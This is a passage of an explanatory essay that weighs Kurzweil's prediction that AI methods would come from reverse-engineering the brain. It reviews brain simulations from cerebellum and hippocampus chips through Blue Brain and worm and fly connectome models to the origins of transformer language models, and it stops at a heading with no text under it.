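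The chip sold well for a few years. Scientific American's *Mimicking Ear Makes Mobile Calls Clear* counted about 50 phone models that used Audience's processor, and repeated a report that the processor had made Apple's voice assistant, Siri, possible on the iPhone 4S. Audience went public in May 2012, but in September it told investors that Apple was unlikely to use its technology in the next iPhone. In May 2015 the microphone maker Knowles announced that it would buy Audience, according to Digital Engineering's *Knowles Corporation to Acquire Audience Inc* (2015), and it paid about $130 million. Knowles later combined Audience's technology with its own in another audio chip, according to the trade site SemiWiki.

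The company Audience is the best commercial example of Kurzweil's approach, but separating a voice from traffic noise is much easier than understanding what the speaker is saying. In *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience*, Watts (2007) recalled arguing four years earlier that researchers knew enough "to begin building" a machine that hears like a person. That claim was more modest than Kurzweil's description of the same work. Engineers have since learned to suppress noise in another way, by training neural networks on pairs of clean and noisy recordings.

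Michael Mauk and his colleagues also enlarged the cerebellum simulation from 10,000 cells to a million, which Kurzweil had said would not be difficult. In *Machine Learning Capabilities of a Simulated Cerebellum* (2017), Hausknecht, Li, Mauk and Stone tested a simulation of this kind on six tasks. It could balance a pendulum and learn to recognise fixed patterns, including handwritten digits. It did badly when the error signal arrived late, because it had no way to link the error to the earlier action that caused it. It also struggled with patterns that unfold over time.

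These results support Kurzweil's view that the cerebellum has a general method that works on more than blinking. They also show the method's limits, because the simulation could not solve the kind of problem a person faces when working out which of forty moves was the mistake in a lost chess game.

Ted Berger's hippocampus project reached human trials, although in a different form from the one Kurzweil described. Berger had planned to replace a disabled part of the hippocampus with a chip. The human version instead stimulates tissue that still works. Hampson, Song, Berger and colleagues (2018) tested it in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures.

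The patients saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. During the task, the researchers recorded neurons in two successive stages of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1. For each patient, they fitted a mathematical model that predicted CA1 firing from CA3 firing. They then stimulated CA1 with the predicted pattern while the patient looked at a new picture. Stimulation improved performance on this task by about 37 percent and on a later recognition test by about 35 percent.

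In a follow-up with less impressive results, Roeder, Hampson and colleagues (2024) tried to strengthen 14 patients' memory for particular categories of picture, such as animals or tools. Performance changed significantly in 22 percent of patient-category combinations, and improvements outnumbered declines by only about two to one. The device may eventually help people with memory loss, but like the 2005 chip, it gives AI engineers no principle they can use.

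### Simulating the cortex

In 2005 the neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland to simulate brain tissue in detail, beginning with the cortex of young rats. At a TED conference in Oxford in July 2009, he said of building a human brain, "we can do it in 10 years".

Markram and his colleagues published their main result in 2015, in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*. They simulated about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with roughly 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, about 500,000 times as many. The team had detailed shapes for only about a thousand neurons, so it made varied copies of them, packed them into the virtual tissue, and used rules to decide where neighbouring cells would connect.

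The simulation reproduced several published experiments that the team had not used to tune it. When the researchers changed the calcium level around the cells, the activity switched between synchronised waves and a less regular state, much as real tissue does. This was a considerable achievement, since nobody had programmed the whole circuit's behaviour directly. However, the simulated tissue did not learn or perform any task. It showed how a piece of cortex might behave but not what it is for, which AI engineers needed to know.

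In January 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's next proposal, the Human Brain Project, for a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about €1.2 billion and a central goal of simulating the whole human brain. The project's leaders later removed a section on cognitive neuroscience from the core plan. In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists criticized the project as too narrow and asked for an independent review in an open letter, which about 800 people eventually signed. A mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism in 2015, and the project replaced its leadership and put more effort into shared tools.

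The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023. It cost about €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million. Its researchers produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a public platform for data and simulations called EBRAINS, and new computers with brain-like circuits. They also built models of individual patients' brains to help surgeons plan epilepsy operations. They did not simulate a human brain, which Markram had said in 2009 could be done within ten years.

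This failure is weaker evidence against Kurzweil than it may seem, because Markram wanted to rebuild the brain from its cells up, while Kurzweil wanted to work out each region's method and discard most of the cellular detail. But both expected data and computing power to produce models quickly. Blue Brain had a powerful supercomputer, but it had to estimate most of the wiring because nobody had measured it.

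Computing has become even less of an obstacle since then. In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions reported a simulation of the mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They ran it on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The simulation is hundreds of times larger than the 2015 one, but a larger simulation does not by itself explain what the mouse's cortex computes.

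The simulation that came closest to modelling thought, Spaun, was much smaller, with 2.5 million simulated neurons. Chris Eliasmith and his colleagues at the University of Waterloo described it in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (2012). It took images of digits as input and wrote its answers with a simulated arm, and it could do eight tasks, including recalling a list and completing a number pattern. Like people, it recalled the first and last items on a list most accurately.

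Spaun was a functional simulation of several abilities at once, so it is the nearest thing to the models Kurzweil expected by the mid-2020s. But Eliasmith's team worked from theory rather than discovering its methods by scanning the brain. They decided what each region should compute, calculated connection strengths that would make the neurons compute it, and used anatomy as a guide to how the regions fit together. The model shows one way a brain might do these tasks. Its designers had planned for all eight of them, and it could not learn to hold a conversation.

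### What a wiring map leaves out

Researchers have had the connectome, or wiring diagram, of the roundworm *C. elegans* and its 302 neurons since 1986, but the wiring alone was not enough to let them simulate the worm. An article in Skeptic used the worm to argue against brain simulation, because "mapping is not the same as modeling" and nobody had built a computer model of its nervous system. The first point is still correct, but people have since built several partial models.

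A wiring map reveals little about the strength of each synapse and does not always show whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. It also leaves out how each cell responds over time and how its connections change as the animal learns. Neurons can influence each other without being directly connected, by releasing molecules called neuropeptides that drift to cells with the right receptors.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma, Dvali and Leifer measured how signals spread between neurons in the worm's head. They used light to activate neurons one at a time while filming the others, and collected data on 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals did not spread as models based on the wiring predicted. Some neurons quickly affected others they weren't directly connected to, and experiments with mutant worms showed that neuropeptides were partly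 responsible. The new measurements predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the wiring did.

A volunteer project called OpenWorm has been trying to simulate the worm since 2011. In one of the most complete attempts so far, Zhao and colleagues (2024) at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence simulated 136 of the worm's neurons in detail and connected them to a simulated body in fluid. The body wriggled towards food in a zigzag path. To get this result, they had to adjust the strengths of the connections until the neurons' activity resembled recordings from real worms. The simulation came 38 years after the first map of the worm's nervous system and covers one kind of behaviour. Real worms also mate, lay eggs and learn to avoid harmful bacteria.

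### Simulated flies

The fruit fly model came much sooner. In October 2024, *Nature* published the complete map of the adult fly's brain alongside *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, by Philip Shiu and his colleagues. Their simulation, built on the map, includes more than 125,000 neurons.

Shiu and his colleagues activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar and tracked how the activity spread. The model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones the fly needs in order to extend its mouthparts and feed. It also predicted how bitter tastes interfere with the response to sugar, and which neurons take part when a fly cleans its antennae. The team tested many of these predictions in living flies by switching neurons on or off with light. About nine in ten of the predictions they compared with experiments were right.

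The model works surprisingly well given how extremely simple it is. Every neuron follows the same equation and stays silent until something stimulates it. The strength of a connection depends only on the number of synapses, and its sign depends on which neurotransmitter the sending cell probably uses. The researchers chose one scaling factor for all the connections. They left out neuropeptides, learning, hunger and differences between cell types. For a short path from a taste to a movement, the wiring apparently determines most of what happens. The same simplifications would be much more damaging in a model of how a fly decides whether to look for food or a mate.

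Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled 64 types of cell in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They took the wiring from the connectome but had no measurements for many properties of the neurons and synapses, so they estimated the missing values by training the model to detect motion in videos. The trained model's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

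This is good evidence that a wiring map can reveal how a circuit works when researchers already know its task. The researchers had to supply the task themselves, and they filled in the unknown values with backpropagation, so a method engineers had developed for artificial networks helped neuroscientists understand a fly's circuit.

Other researchers have moved from the fly's brain to its nerve cord, which controls the legs. Pugliese and colleagues (2025) simulated the cord's wiring and stimulated a type of neuron that makes real flies walk. The simulated motor neurons produced a rhythm suitable for stepping, which the team traced to a circuit of only three neurons. The team had to draw many of the cells' properties at random from a plausible range, so the simulation shows that the wiring can produce such a rhythm, but the fly's actual gait also depends on the properties they had to guess.

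In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company that works on brain emulation, showed a simulated fly that walked, groomed itself and fed. The company had joined a brain model like Shiu's to a simulated body. A few of the model's output neurons gave commands such as walking speed and turning direction, and separate software worked out how to move the legs. The brain model helped choose the behaviour, but programmers had designed the link between brain and body, and the movements did not come from the connectome. The simulation was therefore not a complete copy of a fly, though viewers could easily have mistaken it for one.

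### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Kurzweil believed that better probes would make the brain as easy to understand as a circuit board. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested a version of this idea in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying common neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand completely.

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with 3,510 transistors. Hobbyists had photographed one through a microscope and built an exact simulation from its wiring. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to run three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a behaviour. They had a perfect connectome of the chip and could record every transistor at every moment, which is more than any neuroscientist has had for a brain.

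In one test, the researchers disabled each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study what animals can no longer do after brain damage. Removing any one of about 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while a similar number could each be removed without stopping any. Some of the rest were essential to only one game. These transistors carried out simple operations that the other games happened not to need in the same way, so it would be careless to conclude that they were "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

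They also looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the image, as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to particular sights. They found several, but none had a direct role in producing the image. A statistical method that reduces the whole recording to a few patterns did better, picking out the chip's clock signal and the signal that controls reading from and writing to memory.

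These are real parts of the design, but the methods missed the most important fact about the chip, which is that it fetches instructions from memory and carries them out one after another. Knowing this lets a student understand how the same processor runs three different games, when even a perfect recording would otherwise look like thousands of switches going on and off.

The chip is a harder test than a brain in one way, because losing a single transistor can disable it, while brains have enough redundancy that losing one neuron rarely matters. It is an easier test in other ways, because a brain is far larger, its parts vary much more, and nobody designed it to be understood. The hobbyists did reverse-engineer the 6502, because they already knew what transistors and logic gates do. Watts had a similar advantage with the ear. The experiment therefore shows that researchers need a good idea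 of what a system might be doing before complete data will help them much, not that reverse-engineering is impossible.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded the Allen Institute, had raised a broader objection in October 2011. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that scientists would not understand the brain soon enough for the Singularity to arrive in 2045, the date Kurzweil had predicted.

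AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines Allen and Greaves' argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. There are three ways to get the software: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045.

Allen and Greaves argued that a "complexity brake" slows progress in understanding the brain. As scientists study a natural system more closely, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the structure of the brain "is getting harder as we learn more". Better instruments might therefore produce more data every year without bringing a general theory of the brain any closer. Allen and Greaves thought the same problem would slow attempts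 to duplicate a brain, because that would also require knowing how its parts function together. On building intelligence from scratch, they pointed out that AI programs tended to be brittle, performing well at one task and failing just outside it.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the book and had cited only a 2001 essay. He mainly replied that he had never proposed to simulate a brain from the bottom up without understanding it. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, he said he was looking for "biologically inspired methods that can accelerate work in AI". He also argued, partly from the size of the genome, that the brain must repeat the same patterns many times, so scientists would not need a separate theory for every circuit.

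Kurzweil's other example was Watson, the IBM computer that had beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* earlier that year. He pointed out that it had gained much of its knowledge by reading text, rather than from facts and rules entered by hand.

The record since 2011 supports Allen and Greaves on the human cortex. Researchers know far more about its cells than they did then, but still have no agreed account of how it reasons or uses language. The worm also fits their argument, since closer study revealed a layer of chemical signals that the wiring does not show. The fly fits it less well, because a complete map quickly led to a useful model that ignored most of the complications Allen and Greaves expected to slow progress. How much complexity slows research seems to depend on the question. It has become easier to trace how a taste triggers a movement, but not to explain how an animal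 combines everything it knows to make a plan.

Allen and Greaves did not measure their "complexity brake", and Kurzweil did not measure understanding of the brain, so neither side could say how much harder or easier the work would be in ten years. Allen and Greaves's argument was weakest where they assumed that AI built from scratch would remain brittle, since language models can now do a very wide range of tasks without a theory of the brain.

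Kurzweil was right that Allen and Greaves had partly misdescribed his plan, and his point about repeated patterns remains plausible. But his reply did not show that brain models were arriving on schedule. His best example was Watson, whose designers had not reverse-engineered any part of the brain. Watson supported his optimism about AI but weakened his claim that its methods would come from the brain.

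Robin Hanson agreed in Overcoming Bias that understanding the brain's organisation would be slow, but he took this as support for his older view that copying a brain might come first. The worm is also a problem for that view, since researchers have found even the parts of its 302-neuron nervous system hard to model accurately.

### Brain algorithms in AI systems

Kurzweil expected engineers to extract the algorithms of one brain region after another and use them in AI. No publicly documented leading AI system contains an algorithm obtained this way. Companies keep many details of their newest models secret, so an exception could exist, but the basic methods they have described come from other sources.

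AI has borrowed from the brain. Nearly all leading systems still use some descendant of McCulloch and Pitts's artificial neuron, which accidentally laid the foundation of the field, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025). But the artificial neuron long predates the brain research Kurzweil was predicting.

The strongest candidate for an algorithm taken from the brain is the convolutional network, which for years was the standard method for recognising images. In the late 1950s and 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. They found that some cells respond to an edge at a particular place and others respond to the same edge anywhere within a small area. Kunihiko Fukushima used this arrangement in an artificial network in 1980, and Yann LeCun and others later trained similar networks with backpropagation.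 This is an example of the reverse-engineering Kurzweil described, but it needed only a few electrodes and came decades before his forecast. Many newer image systems have dropped most of the design.

Speech recognition is a weaker candidate. Many systems, including OpenAI's Whisper, first convert sound to a frequency scale that represents low pitches in finer detail than high ones, as the human ear does. But psychologists worked out that scale in the 1930s by asking people to compare tones, and the systems learn all later processing from recordings.

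In research on learning from reward, ideas mostly passed from AI to neuroscience. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto drew on research on animal behaviour and computing to develop temporal-difference learning, in which a program updates its predictions whenever its expectations change. In the 1990s neuroscientists realised that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire much as this method predicts. They could interpret the recordings because AI researchers had already written down the algorithm.

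Yamins, DiCarlo and colleagues (2014) compared several models of vision with recordings from the higher visual cortex of macaques. Artificial neural networks optimised to recognise objects predicted the neurons' responses better than models designed to imitate the visual system. One of the less accurate models came from the group of Tomaso Poggio, whose work Kurzweil had cited as an example of brain research helping AI.

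Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) found that some language models could predict much of the activity in people's language regions as they read or listened to sentences. Feghhi and colleagues (2024) showed that part of this match came from simple features, such as a word's position in a passage, which predicted much of the same activity in one widely used dataset. Even a perfect match would leave neuroscientists with a second system they do not fully understand, but they can record every unit in an artificial network and change any connection, which nobody can do in a human brain.

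## What did Kurzweil say about language models in 2024, and is he right?

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil presented language models as evidence that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He attributed their success to many-layered neural networks, plentiful training data and cheap computing, and wrote that such networks were "re-creating the powers of the neocortex", the outer layer of the brain. He was largely right about why the networks succeeded, but nobody derived them from scans of the neocortex, and they resemble it only loosely.

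Kurzweil published a theory of the neocortex after he wrote about brain scanning and before he wrote about language models. The theory changed what he thought engineers needed to learn from the brain.

### One algorithm for the whole neocortex

In 2005, Kurzweil wanted researchers to study several hundred brain regions and extract a method from each. By 2012, when he published *How to Create a Mind*, he thought most of the job was much smaller. "Neocortex is neocortex," he told O'Keefe. "It all runs the same algorithm." He knew this conflicted with much of neuroscience, where researchers look for different algorithms in different regions.

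He called his idea the pattern recognition theory of mind. On this theory, the neocortex consists of about 300 million copies of one module. Each module has roughly 100 neurons and learns to recognise one pattern. (That makes 30 billion neurons, about twice the current estimate, but the theory does not depend on the exact number.)

The modules form a hierarchy. When someone reads, the lowest ones respond to the strokes of a letter, the next ones to whole letters, and the ones above to words. Signals also travel downwards. If a coffee stain hides the end of "appl", the module for "apple" sends a signal to the module for "e", which then responds to weaker evidence. Kurzweil thought the same arrangement continues up to abstract ideas, and that people build the hierarchy as they learn.

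If he was right, researchers would need to understand only one module and the rules that connect it to others, so scanning every region would be much less important. Kurzweil still followed the scanning trends, and according to a review at Fourmilab, new discoveries forced him to revise the manuscript several times. But he also relied on thought experiments. For example, most people can recite the alphabet but struggle to do it backwards, which he took as a sign that the brain stores memories as sequences.

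Several reviewers saw a possible source for the theory in Kurzweil's own earlier software. In a passage quoted by The New Atlantis, the writer Ari Schulman called it a minor variation on ideas Kurzweil had used decades earlier to build text-recognition systems, and a reviewer in Berfrois also noted its likeness to his word-recognition machines. If they were right, Kurzweil had partly reversed his plan to build AI by studying the brain, because he took a method that worked in software and proposed that the brain uses it.

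### Software for a digital neocortex

In 2012 Kurzweil was unimpressed by neural networks, the method behind today's language models. He preferred hierarchical hidden Markov models, which he had used in speech recognition. A hidden Markov model treats data, such as a recording of speech, as the product of a sequence of hidden states, such as the speech sounds the speaker intended. It learns how likely each state is to follow another and to produce each observation. In the hierarchical version, a state can contain its own sequence of states, as a word contains letters. Kurzweil planned to tune the system with a genetic algorithm, which tries many variants of a design, keeps the best and combines them.

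In *How to Make a Mind*, an extract from the book, Kurzweil (2013) described how he would educate such a system. He would start with networks that could already recognise speech, printed characters and the structure of language. The system would then read documents from the web, mastering about one conceptual level at a time, and reread them to reach the next. He noted that billions of pages were available.

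He also wanted to add parts that the brain lacks. A "critical-thinking module" would constantly check the system's ideas for contradictions and try to resolve them. Another module would search for open questions in one field and try to answer them with ideas from others. People can apparently keep track of only about four lists at once when working through a problem, and he saw no reason to build that limit into a machine.

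The plan to learn from huge quantities of ordinary text was good, and developers of language models do this. But they train all the layers together instead of teaching one conceptual level at a time, and training determines what each layer represents.

Kurzweil's evidence that software was heading in this direction included Watson, IBM's quiz-show computer, and Wolfram|Alpha, which computes answers from data its makers have checked. Stephen Wolfram, who created Wolfram|Alpha, told him that self-learning systems like Watson were right about 80 percent of the time and his own about 90 percent. Kurzweil cautioned that users learn which questions each system is good at. He wanted to combine the two approaches.

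Neither program came from brain research. His better example was Mobileye, a system that warns drivers of collisions. He said it was based partly on a model of vision by Tomaso Poggio, the MIT researcher he had also cited in 2005. He gave no details, so it is hard to tell how much the brain model contributed.

### Gary Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a psychologist then at New York University, reviewed the theory in *The New Yorker* in November 2012. He thought only the name was new, since the theory resembled Kunihiko Fukushima's 1980 model of vision and, even more closely, the work of Jeff Hawkins, who had also proposed that the neocortex runs one procedure. Marcus wanted Kurzweil to prove the theory with a working program. He pointed out that many hierarchical pattern recognisers already existed and that they often performed poorly.

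Marcus also doubted that one principle could explain the mind. In an interview that year, he argued that intelligence is more than pattern-matching and that the mind is a "kluge", a clumsy patchwork left by evolution (Lifeboat Foundation, *Gary Marcus on AI*). He still did not think AI researchers should ignore the brain. His interviewer, Danaylov (2012), writes in *Gary Marcus on AI* that Marcus thought the best approach lay between neuroscience and psychology.

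The objection that Kurzweil had no working program was fair, and no leading AI system since has used the design he proposed. Marcus's doubts about hierarchical pattern recognisers have held up less well. A few weeks before his review, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with an eight-layer neural network. The network was a hierarchical pattern recogniser, though of the kind Kurzweil had passed over. Its top five guesses missed the correct label for 15.3 percent of the images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

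Kurzweil may have changed his mind about neural networks soon afterwards, when he went to work among people who built them. He had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, about support for a company based on his ideas. According to MIT Technology Review's *Deep Learning*, Page told him that an independent company would struggle to get the data and computing it needed, and suggested he join Google. Kurzweil started there in January 2013, partly because of Google's progress in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

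### Why neural networks won, in Kurzweil's account

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil divided the history of AI into two schools: the symbolic school, which wrote down rules for solving a problem, and the connectionist school, which built networks of simple units that learn from examples.

Kurzweil thought the symbolic school had run into a "complexity ceiling". A program with n rules has 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, any of which might produce a mistake. Ten rules have 1,023 combinations, and a hundred have more than 10³⁰. Most combinations are harmless, but he argued that at some point a new rule causes more mistakes than it fixes. This plausibly explains why large rule-based systems are hard to maintain, though the formula doesn't predict where the ceiling lies.

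To explain the other school, Kurzweil recalled a 1964 visit to Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early neural network at Cornell. It recognised printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt told him that feeding its output into another layer, and then another, would make it more general, but Rosenblatt died in 1971, before he could test this. Kurzweil credited the recent surge in AI to the use of many layers, which became practical once computing was cheap enough and training examples were plentiful.

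None of the advances in this history depended on a brain scan. Kurzweil acknowledged that engineers had devised neural networks "before we had a detailed understanding" of how biological ones are organised. He described neural networks as "(at least roughly) modeled" on the mammalian brain. Poggio appears in the new book too, but now as someone surprised by progress. In October 2014 he estimated that a machine that could describe an image's content was at least two decades away, and Google demonstrated one the next month.

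Kurzweil gets some details of the history wrong. He wrote that researchers largely ignored connectionism until the mid-2010s, but banks were already using neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s. He also suggested that a network needs feedback to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on, but two layers can do this without feedback. One unit detects whether either input is on, another detects whether both are, and a third fires if the first is active and the second isn't.

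He was also vague about how a many-layered network learns. He suggested raising and lowering the strength of each connection to see which works better, in a step-by-step recipe largely repeated from the notes to the 2005 book. He added that this is slow and that other methods exist, but he did not name backpropagation in the recipe. In a network with 175 billion connections, a single round of adjustments would take at least 175 billion runs if each connection were tested separately. Backpropagation calculates all the adjustments from one forward and one backward pass through the network. Without something like it, extra layers and cheap chips would have helped little.

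### What he thought language models still lacked

According to *The human mind and AI are now closer than ever* (2024), an article about the book, Kurzweil described how a language model breaks text into pieces and learns what words mean from how people use them in context, rather than from a dictionary or a grammar book. Christopher Wink's notes on the book mention GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and the move from "few-shot" learning, where a user shows the model a few solved examples before giving it a new one, to "zero-shot" learning, where the user only states the task.

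Losey (2024), in *Ray Kurzweil's New Book*, lists three gaps that Kurzweil saw between the language models of the time and human-level AI:

- **Contextual memory:** a model could keep only a limited amount of text in view, so it lost track of earlier parts of a long exchange.
- **Common sense:** it lacked a robust picture of how the real world works.
- **Social interaction:** it missed things that text conveys poorly, such as tone of voice and some kinds of humour.

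According to Losey, Kurzweil thought developers would close all three by 2029 without much difficulty. He also discussed language models' tendency to state false things confidently.

The third gap shows how much his thinking had changed. In 2005 he linked emotional intelligence to the brain's spindle cells, which researchers did not yet understand. In 2024 he attributed the gap to what text leaves out. Developers can respond to that by also training models on speech and video, which requires no new knowledge of spindle cells.

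### Did he acknowledge the change of route?

The two books give the same date but rely on different ways of getting there.

| | *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the software | Methods extracted from brain regions, combined with existing AI | Many-layered neural networks trained on large datasets |
| Role of brain scanning | Supplies the data for models of each region, with help from nanobots in the 2020s | Has no part in closing the three gaps; brain-computer interfaces come after human-level AI |
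| Evidence offered | Models of the cerebellum and hearing; trends in scanning and computing | GPT-4, Gemini and game-playing programs; the trend in computing prices |
| Definition of success | The Turing test, with an average educated person as the standard | The Turing test, passed by a machine that is better than the best people in most fields |
| Date | By the end of 2029 | By 2029 |

Kurzweil presented this as one continuous forecast. When he repeated the 2029 prediction, he said he had made it in 1999 and again in 2005, and listed the AI achievements that made him confident. He did not mention at that point that he had expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. A reviewer for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, read the new book as an argument that events were proving the old one right.

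Kurzweil had expected the most important new insights to come from brain research, but his account of language models includes no such insights. He could reply that his predicted route to human-level AI never changed. That is partly fair, because his 2005 forecast allowed for methods with no basis in the brain and already listed neural networks.

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil wrote that a key advantage of neural networks is that they allow people "to solve problems without understanding them". This is especially hard to reconcile with his 2005 argument, which ruled out "simple tricks" that fell short of mastering the principles of human intelligence. If engineers can solve the problem without understanding it, they don't need a science of the brain first. Kurzweil also warned that nobody can easily tell how a large network reaches its answers, and he described researchers' efforts to find out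 by reverse-engineering the AI itself.

Kurzweil also changed the order of events. In 2005 he expected nanobots to help people build human-level AI. In 2024 he expected people to build brain-computer interfaces "aided by superhuman AI". Losey quotes him as expecting these to eventually use tiny electrodes that reach the brain through the bloodstream. Kurzweil expected the interfaces to connect a person's neocortex to remote computers in the 2030s. He still thought people might one day upload their memories and personalities to a digital medium.

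Kurzweil's definition of success became more demanding. In 2005 he expected machines to match leading experts in every discipline only after 2029. In 2024 he wrote that a machine able to pass the Turing test would already surpass the best people in most fields, and would have to hide this from the judges. Losey reads him as requiring the highest human level in every field. Kurzweil kept the 2029 date despite the stricter definition, so he was more optimistic about AI in 2024 than in 2005, even though brain research had not delivered the software he expected from it.

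### How developers make a language model

Developers begin by splitting text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. A typical method starts with single characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often, and merges it into a new token. For example, it may merge "t" and "h" into "th", then "th" and "e" into "the". After tens of thousands of merges, common words are single tokens and rare words consist of several. The network represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that starts out random and changes during training.

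The next step is attention, which lets the network use earlier words to interpret the current one. Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet". The next word should be "are" rather than "is", because the subject is "keys". For each token, the network computes three new vectors: a query, which represents what the token is looking for; a key, which represents what it has to offer; and a value, which holds the information it will pass on. The network compares the query for "cabinet" with the key of each token up to that point. With q for the query, kⱼ for the key of token j, and d for the length of these vectors, the weight on token j is:

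wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d)

The sum runs over all the tokens available to the network, so the weights add up to one. If "keys" scores 2 and "cabinet" scores 0, and there are no other words, "keys" gets a weight of e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, and "cabinet" gets 0.12. The network multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results. It learns to produce queries and keys that pick out useful words, without anyone programming it to look for the subject of a sentence.

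The model has to compare every token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. This is one reason for the limited contextual memory on Kurzweil's list.

After attention, the result goes through ordinary layers of artificial neurons. A network designed this way, called a transformer, repeats these two steps many times (96 in GPT-3) and then gives a probability for every possible next token.

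In the main stage of training, developers show the network real text and measure how well it predicts each token. If it gave the correct token a probability p, its error is −ln p. A probability of 0.25 gives an error of about 1.39, and raising it to 0.5 cuts the error to about 0.69. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how changing the strength of each connection would affect the error. If increasing a connection's strength by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.002, the training program reduces that strength slightly. It repeats this for billions of connections, over trillions of tokens.

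The result is good at continuing text but not reliably helpful. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, and then on people's judgements. In work that OpenAI published in 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues asked about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank answers the network produced. The researchers then trained a second network to predict the rankings, and used its scores as rewards in training the first. People preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion connections trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

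Developers also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model tries a mathematics or programming problem many times, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek described how it used this method to train its R1 model.

### Where the ingredients came from

| Ingredient | Origin | Kind of source |
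|---|---|---|
| Artificial neurons | McCulloch and Pitts in 1943; Rosenblatt's networks from the late 1950s | A loose idea about neurons |
| Tokens | A 1994 method for compressing data, which translation researchers adapted in 2015 | Engineering |
| Words as vectors | Linguists' work on the contexts of words; psychologists' neural networks in the 1980s | Linguistics and psychology |
| Attention | A 2014 machine-translation system; the transformer, from Google in 2017 | Engineering, with a name from psychology |
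| Next-token prediction | Andrey Markov's letter counts in 1913; Claude Shannon's information theory in 1948 | Mathematics and engineering |
| Backpropagation | Calculus, applied to neural networks in the 1970s and 1980s | Mathematics and engineering |
| Reinforcement learning | Studies of how animals learn from reward; control theory | Psychology and engineering |

None of these ingredients came from detailed data about the brain. Attention, for example, was developed to improve machine translation, though it sounds like a discovery from neuroscience. Earlier translation systems encoded a whole sentence as one vector before translating it, and they did badly on long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the network use different words from the original sentence as it produced each part of the translation. Three years later, *Attention Is All You Need*,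 by eight researchers at Google, presented a design that kept attention and removed most of the other machinery. This design could process all the words of a training sentence at the same time, which suited graphics chips. The newspaper article about Kurzweil's book compares this kind of parallel processing to the brain's, but the designers wanted it because it made training faster.

Backpropagation is an even clearer case, since Kurzweil himself had ruled it out in 2005 as a description of how real brains learn.

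### The case for a debt to neuroscience

Demis Hassabis, who studied memory as a neuroscientist before co-founding DeepMind, made the opposing case with three colleagues in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They argued that neuroscience can inspire new algorithms. It can also show that an existing algorithm is worth pursuing, because a method the brain uses is likely to be part of a general intelligence.

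Hassabis and his colleagues had good examples of neuroscience inspiring AI methods. DeepMind's program for playing Atari games stored past experiences and trained on them again later, an approach partly inspired by the hippocampus, which replays recent activity while an animal rests. Another DeepMind method drew on research into how synapses become stable. It protected connections that mattered for old tasks while a network learned new ones. Hassabis and his colleagues were interested in the brain's methods and treated biological detail as a guide rather than a requirement, which is close to what Kurzweil meant by functional simulation.

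Sejnowski helped develop neural networks in the 1980s. In *Are brains and AI converging?*, he adds convolutional networks and temporal-difference learning to the list.

The brain has also arguably influenced AI much more than a list of borrowed algorithms suggests. Neural networks performed poorly for decades, and most AI researchers gave up on them. Some of those who persisted, including Hinton and Sejnowski, did so because the brain was proof that a large network of simple units could be intelligent. They might have given up too without that example.

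This argument is persuasive about the history of AI, but it gives little support to Kurzweil's forecast. People already knew in 1950 that brains are intelligent and consist of connected neurons, but Kurzweil predicted that much more detailed knowledge, from scanners that did not yet exist, would provide the missing methods. Most of Hassabis's examples from before 2005 came from electrodes and behavioural experiments, and the newer ones, such as replay, are not basic parts of a language model. The transformer appeared a month before his article and soon became the basis of nearly all the leading systems.

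### Do the networks work like a neocortex?

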